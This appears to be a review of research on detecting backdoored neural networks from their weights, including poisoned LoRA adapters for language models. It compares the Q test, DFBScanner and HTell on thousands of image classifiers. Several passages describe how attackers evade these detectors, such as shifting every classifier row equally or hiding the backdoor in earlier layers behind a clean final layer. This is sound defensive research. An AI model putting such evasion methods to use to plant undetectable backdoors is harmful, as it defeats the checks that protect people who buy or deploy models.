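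Huster and colleagues needed about 50 labelled models to train a reliable detector. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) used 20 numbers computed from the attention weights to classify every test adapter correctly in three families of language models with two to three billion parameters. According to Khilar, training used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each family. These results show that it is possible to detect a backdoor from a language model's weights, but only with a large collection of similar models.

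### TrojAI's verdict on weight analysis

The TrojAI programme's final report, by Reese and colleagues, includes the 2021 signature among several ways to detect backdoors from weights, but gives no new detection rates for the Q test.

It concludes overall that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models, but that its effectiveness "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". On large models, the programme had more success with trigger inversion, a slower approach that searches for an input pattern that activates the backdoor.

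Reese and colleagues attribute the decline to spare capacity. A small network needs nearly all its weights for a hard task, so a backdoor has to disturb them noticeably, whereas a backdoor in a large network with an easy task can consist of many small changes. Huster and colleagues saw a pattern consistent with this in question answering, where their detector did worse on RoBERTa than on the less complex language models DistilBERT and Electra.

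The programme's direct evidence is a plot showing that detection accuracy falls as models grow, with the dataset and trigger type held constant. Reese and colleagues advise interpreting it cautiously. Larger models give the detector more numbers to process, so it needs more labelled models to learn from, and the models also differed in architecture. Some of the decline may therefore come from the detector's training rather than from better-hidden backdoors. The plot also covers only trained detectors, so it does not show how row means change with model size. The 2026 retests examined that question for image classifiers.

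### Comparing classifier rows with early layers

A March 2026 study of vision transformers again used the classifier's rows, but in a different way. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token gathers information from the patches, and the final layer takes that token's features as input. Every layer adds its output to the same running total, so an early layer can add something that directly favours one class.

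Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, reasoned that a backdoor might create such a shortcut. For each class, they multiplied its row $c_i$ by the output weights $W$ of the first few layers. A large entry in $c_i^\top W$, positive or negative, means that an early layer can strongly affect that class's score. The class's total $s_i$ grows with the number of entries whose size exceeds a threshold $t$. They then compared the two highest totals:

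$$Z = \frac{s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{second}}}{\max(\text{standard deviation of the other totals},\ t)}.$$

A value above 3 marks the top class as the suspected target. Like Q, this value measures the gap at the top, but it divides that gap by the spread of the other classes instead of the full range, so one very low class distorts it less. The method needs no images and takes about a minute per model.

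Karayalçin and colleagues tried the method on public models trained on three image datasets, with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. It easily detected WaNet, which warps the picture slightly, and BPP, which subtly reduces its range of colours. Results were often borderline for SSBA, which adds a different faint pattern to each picture. The method failed on triggers confined to a patch, such as TrojanNN's.

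Their analysis of the layers suggests a reason. A faint change across the whole picture is detectable in each patch separately, so the model passes this information to the extra token early. For a fixed pattern, the model has to recognise different parts in different places, and the information reaches the token only after the layers that the method inspects. The Q test had the opposite strengths in 2021, doing better on polygon patches than on filters, so the two tests might complement each other. However, the 2021 results come from different architectures, and Karayalçin and colleagues did not compare the methods.

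It is also unclear how well the method would work for a buyer. The study reports results for many combinations of threshold and number of layers, but does not recommend one for unknown models. A buyer who tried many combinations would have many chances of a false alarm, and the study gives no false positive rate for clean models.

Karayalçin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls training could evade the method. Judging from the formula, the attacker may not even need to retrain the network. Adding the same list of numbers to every classifier row leaves the predictions and Q unchanged, but it alters $c_i^\top W$ for every class. If the added numbers are large enough, nearly all entries exceed the threshold, every class gets about the same total, and $Z$ falls towards zero. A defender could undo this change by subtracting the average row from each row before computing the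 totals.

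## The 2026 retests on thousands of image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 tried the Q test on a far wider range of image classifiers than Fields and colleagues had. Each introduces a new detector and compares it with seven older methods, including the Q test. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu and colleagues present DFBScanner, which computes dozens of statistics from the final layer. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu and colleagues present HTell, which feeds random numbers into the head, the part of the network that turns features into scores.

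The papers are not independent replications, because they share six of seven authors, use benchmarks of almost the same design, and both promote a rival to the Q test. However, Yu and colleagues retuned the Q test's threshold on labelled networks, an advantage that a buyer would not have.

### Lower detection rates than in 2021

The benchmarks cover handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and photographs in 200 classes (Tiny ImageNet). The backdoors come from ten attacks, ranging from BadNets patches to faint changes across the whole picture, usually with a poisoning rate of 10%. The table shows the DFBScanner paper's results for the Q test.

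| Dataset | Backdoored networks | Clean networks | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 22 | 15.0% | 45.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 180 | 66 | 56.7% | 7.6% |
| GTSRB | 720 | 78 | 75.7% | 9.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 280 | 44 | 42.5% | 4.5% |
| All | 1,200 | 210 | 64.1% | 11.4% |

GTSRB supplies more than half of the backdoored networks, so it dominates the overall detection rate. If each dataset counted equally, the rate would be about 47%.

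In the HTell paper, the Q test detected 57.8% of 1,350 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 15.5% of 232 clean ones. The difference between the papers probably comes from SqueezeNet, an architecture that the HTell benchmark adds with 150 backdoored and 24 clean networks. The Q test's figures for Tiny ImageNet are identical in both papers. If the other non-SqueezeNet networks are also the same, the published rates imply that the Q test detected 11 of the 150 backdoored SqueezeNets. On GTSRB, it would have detected 3 of the 120 backdoored SqueezeNets and wrongly flagged all 13 clean ones.

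Those GTSRB figures look like the result of random guessing. Yu and colleagues appear to count a detection only if the detector also names the right target class, and random guesses among 43 classes would be right about three times in 120. SqueezeNet applies a ReLU to the class scores, which blocks some of the weight updates that the 2021 argument relies on.

The stricter scoring also makes the results less directly comparable with those from 2021, when Fields and colleagues counted any flagged backdoored network as a detection. The scoring change may account for some of the drop from their 98% on polygon triggers, but the false positive rate is also about three times as high.

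Of the other older detectors, only BARBIE, which searches for anomalies in a network's later layers, had a higher detection rate, but it wrongly flagged 59% of clean networks. Neural Cleanse detected 45% to 47% of backdoored networks, even though it had access to pictures. Yu and colleagues ran the older methods on only part of their benchmarks because several are slow, but the Q test took about 0.2 milliseconds per network, so they could easily have run it on all of them.

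### Near-perfect on some architectures, useless on others

The averages hide large differences between architectures. On GoogLeNet, the Q test detected every backdoor from all ten attacks, with false positive rates of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on GTSRB. The signature can therefore be clear even when the trigger is a faint change to the whole image.

Yu and colleagues also trained networks with eight patch triggers that varied in size, position and colour. The table combines both papers' Q test results on these networks.

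| Architecture | Values the features can take | Detected on CIFAR-10 | Detected on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | zero or positive | 32 of 32 | 40 of 40 |
| ResNet18 | zero or positive | 31 of 32 | 40 of 40 |
| VGG16 | zero or positive | 1 of 32 | 18 of 40 |
| CNN6 (a small network) | not stated | 1 of 32 | 34 of 40 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | positive or negative | 19 of 32 | 31 of 40 |
| PreActResNet18 | positive or negative | 0 of 32 | 0 of 40 |

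PreActResNet18 is a variant of ResNet18 that applies normalisation and ReLU before each convolution instead of after it. Its final features can therefore be negative, so the 2021 argument no longer predicts a high row mean for the target. The test detected 0 of 72 backdoored PreActResNet18 networks and 71 of 72 ResNet18 networks, as expected if the sign of the features matters. The Tiny ImageNet results give further support. There, the Q test failed on PreActResNet18 and on a vision transformer, which together make up half of the 280 backdoored networks. If it detected almost none of those, it must have detected about 85% of the rest.

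The test can still work when a network has negative features. It detected 50 of 72 backdoors in EfficientNet-B3. That network's last activation function, SiLU, never outputs less than about −0.28, so the features may be positive enough on average for the argument to hold approximately.

Negative features also can't explain the failures on VGG16. Reese and colleagues had already suggested that backdoors may be easier to see in the weights of ResNet-like networks than in those of VGG-like ones. Yu and colleagues give a possible reason in the DFBScanner paper, where their detector is weakest on VGG16 and CNN6. These networks end in several fully connected layers, so the backdoor's effect can spread across them instead of concentrating in the last one. ResNet18 and GoogLeNet have only one such layer. The same explanation could apply to MNIST, where at least one of the two architectures also ends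 in several fully connected layers.

The signature sometimes appears even in VGG16. The Q test detected all 22 VGG16 backdoors made with Adaptive-patch, an attack that keeps the features of triggered pictures close to those of clean ones. According to the 2021 argument, this closeness should make the target row gain weight on the features of every class, but Yu and colleagues did not test whether it explains the result.

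LOTUS, another attack designed to evade detection, divides the pictures into groups and gives each group its own trigger. The Q test caught only 4 of 22 LOTUS backdoors in ResNet18, though it had found nearly every backdoor triggered by an ordinary patch in the same architecture.

### Network size and poisoning rate

In the HTell paper, Yu and colleagues also tested the effect of network size directly. They trained ResNet18, ResNet34 and ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 with the eight patch triggers and two target classes, which gave 16 backdoored networks for each size and poisoning rate.

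| Network | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison | Clean networks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 2 of 20 |
| ResNet34 | 11 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 4 of 20 |
| ResNet50 | 10 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 3 of 20 |

Detection did not fall steadily with size, which is evidence that size alone does not explain the test's failures. But ResNet50 has only about twice as many weights as ResNet18, so the result is weak evidence about much larger models. The differences between the networks are also small enough to be due to chance. In the earlier patch experiment, the Q test missed 1 of 32 ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, a set that included the same triggers and targets. In this experiment it missed 3 of 16 at the same poisoning rate, perhaps because Yu and colleagues set the thresholds on different networks.

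More poison made the backdoors easier to find, as in 2021. Across the three sizes, the test caught 32 of 48 backdoors at 1% poison, 40 at 5% and 43 at 10%.

The result at 1% is also relevant to the code models, where a low poisoning rate was one possible reason for the missing signature. With $C$ equal classes and poisoning rate $r$, the first training step raises the target's row mean in proportion to $r(C-1)/C$. This factor is 0.009 for ten classes and 1% poison, slightly less than the 0.010 for two classes and 2% poison. The Q test still caught two thirds of the image backdoors, so a small initial increase does not necessarily prevent a signature from forming.

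### How a trigger wins without a high row mean

Yu and colleagues explain the uneven results by splitting the target's winning margin into parts. Take a picture with clean features $z$, and let the trigger change them to $z + \delta$. The target class $t$ then beats another class $j$ by

$$s_t - s_j = (W_t - W_j)z + (W_t - W_j)\delta + (b_t - b_j).$$

The first term comes from the clean features, the second from the change the trigger makes to them, and the third from the biases.

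Suppose the picture shows a dog and its clean features put the target 6 points behind "dog". Training can reduce this deficit as Fields and colleagues expected, by raising the target's weights on the features of every class. It can also raise only the weights on the features that the trigger switches on. If the trigger raises five features by 3 each, adding 0.5 to each of those five weights adds 7.5 points to the target's score. This overcomes the deficit but barely changes the mean of a row of 512 weights. Raising the target's bias also reduces the deficit, without changing the row mean.

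Where features can be negative, a backdoor can lower the mean weight of the target row. In the DFBScanner paper, Yu and colleagues plotted the weights of two PreActResNet18 networks with faint triggers and found an unusually long tail of negative weights in the target row. In a ResNet18 network attacked with Blended, which mixes a second image into the input image, the target class had the highest bias but no clear increase in its weights.

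These are only a few example networks. The formula holds for any successful backdoor, so it can be used to find which changes could produce one, but not to predict which of them training will make. A comparison of individual statistics on 780 backdoored networks is better evidence that the change varies. The best single statistic identified the right target in 94.3% of the networks for GTSRB and 89.3% for Tiny ImageNet, but only 67.3% for CIFAR-10.

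On most architectures, the statistics that worked best were the length of a class's row (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) and a closely related measure. Large weights increase a row's length whether they are positive or negative, whereas positive and negative weights can cancel out in the row mean.

### Backdoors that begin in a pretrained encoder

The HTell paper includes a case in which an attacker publishes a backdoored encoder, a pretrained network that turns pictures into features. The user adds a new final layer and trains only that layer, using correctly labelled pictures. Yu and colleagues built 120 such classifiers with two attacks and two datasets, and the Q test detected 3 of them.

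The 2021 argument depends on poisoned examples pushing up the target's row, but here the head is never trained on any. The encoder gives a triggered picture features that resemble those of the target class, and a normally trained head then assigns it to that class. In the margin, $\delta$ alone accounts for the switch, so the target's row needs no unusual weights. The attacker never changed the final layer, so it is the wrong place to look for the backdoor.

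HTell nevertheless caught 119 of the 120, with no false alarms among 60 clean classifiers. The heads had two hidden layers before the final one, and HTell tests the entire head. Training on a backdoored encoder's features may therefore leave traces that the last layer's row means don't show. However, Yu and colleagues set HTell's thresholds using other classifiers built in the same way. If many of these shared an encoder with the test classifiers, the thresholds may be fitted to that encoder's features, and HTell could do worse on classifiers that use a new encoder.

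### All-to-all backdoors

All-to-all attacks have no single target class, so there is no single high row for the Q test to find. Yu and colleagues replaced it with a variant that compares the network's list of row means with the average list from clean networks. In the HTell paper, this variant detected 550 of 700 all-to-all backdoors, or 79%, but wrongly flagged 31% of clean networks. On GoogLeNet, where the original test had been perfect against single-target attacks, the variant flagged 51% of the backdoored networks and 47% of the clean ones, which is little better than guessing. A similar variant of HTell detected 693 of the 700 backdoors and wrongly flagged 4% of clean networks.

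### Two detectors that use more than the row mean

DFBScanner computes 62 statistics for each class from the final layer's weights and biases. They include the mean, length and spread of the class's row, its similarity to other rows, and several measures of how far each value lies from those of the other classes. For each architecture and dataset, Yu and colleagues selected the most useful statistics and averaged them into one score per class. DFBScanner flags a network if its list of scores differs enough from the average for clean networks, then reports the class with the highest score as the target.

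The method detected 97.2% of backdoored networks, with a false positive rate of 1.0%, on the same 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks as the Q test. On the full benchmark of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean networks, the detection rate was the same but the false positive rate was 4.2%. Detection was much lower for CNN6 on CIFAR-10, at 66%. Inspection takes about a millisecond.

HTell feeds random feature vectors into the head and checks whether one class receives unusually high probabilities. If a backdoor has enlarged the range of features that the network assigns to the target class, more of the random vectors should fall within that range. On 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean networks, HTell detected 99.0% of the backdoored ones with a false positive rate of 2.1%, taking about 13 milliseconds per network.

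For a head with a single linear layer, HTell is closely related to the row mean. When features cannot be negative, it draws each one at random between 0 and 1. The average score of class $i$ is then

$$\frac{d}{2}\bar w_i + b_i,$$

so the row mean still counts, but so does the bias. When features can be negative, HTell draws them from a normal distribution centred on zero. The row mean then drops out of the average score, leaving only the bias, while the spread of the scores is proportional to the row's length. A class with a long row is therefore more likely to receive very high scores. This would explain how HTell can find backdoors that raise the bias or add large negative weights. The choice of distribution matters in practice, since detection on PreActResNet18 fell from 98.1% to 57.1% when Yu and colleagues used the wrong one.

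Both detectors inspect a network without using any pictures, but they need example networks to set their thresholds. Yu and colleagues used 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks for DFBScanner, and 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks for HTell. The examples don't have to include every attack. DFBScanner's detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell by two percentage points when its examples covered only a random half of the attacks. But Yu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing settings for a new architecture can be hard.

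The 2026 retests also included trials of both detectors on unlabelled collections of clean and backdoored networks. DFBScanner flagged networks whose scores differed from the rest, which picked out 17 of the 18 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and none of the 126 clean ones. Because this method compares similar models with each other, it could help a repository that holds many of them but not a buyer with only one.

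### Attackers who know the method

Yu and colleagues tested both detectors against attackers who know how the detectors work. One kind penalises unusual weights and biases in the final layer during training, much as Fields and colleagues had done with row means in 2021. This cut detection rates to between 39% and 65%, depending on the detector and dataset. It also lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points and attack success by 2.2 to 2.7 points.

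Another attacker keeps a clean model's final layer and trains the backdoor into the earlier layers, an evasion that Fields and colleagues described in their poster. Against this attack, the new detectors' rates fell to between 2.5% and 12%. The Q test cannot detect the backdoor because it examines only the final layer, which is unchanged from the clean model.

The papers report different effects of this evasion on attack success and clean accuracy. In the DFBScanner paper, attack success fell by 8 to 9 percentage points and clean accuracy by 2 to 3. In the HTell paper, attack success rose by half a point, which is effectively no change, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point. Both papers used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and neither explains the difference. If the HTell figures are typical, an attacker has little reason to avoid this evasion.

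HTell recovered most of its detection rate when Yu and colleagues fed the random vectors into the block just before the head. It then detected 92% of the backdoors on CIFAR-10 and 89% on GTSRB, but Yu and colleagues give no false positive rate for this version. An attacker who expected this could try to keep that block unchanged too, but they did not test such an attack. The Q test can't use an earlier layer in the same way, because earlier layers don't have a separate row of weights for each class.
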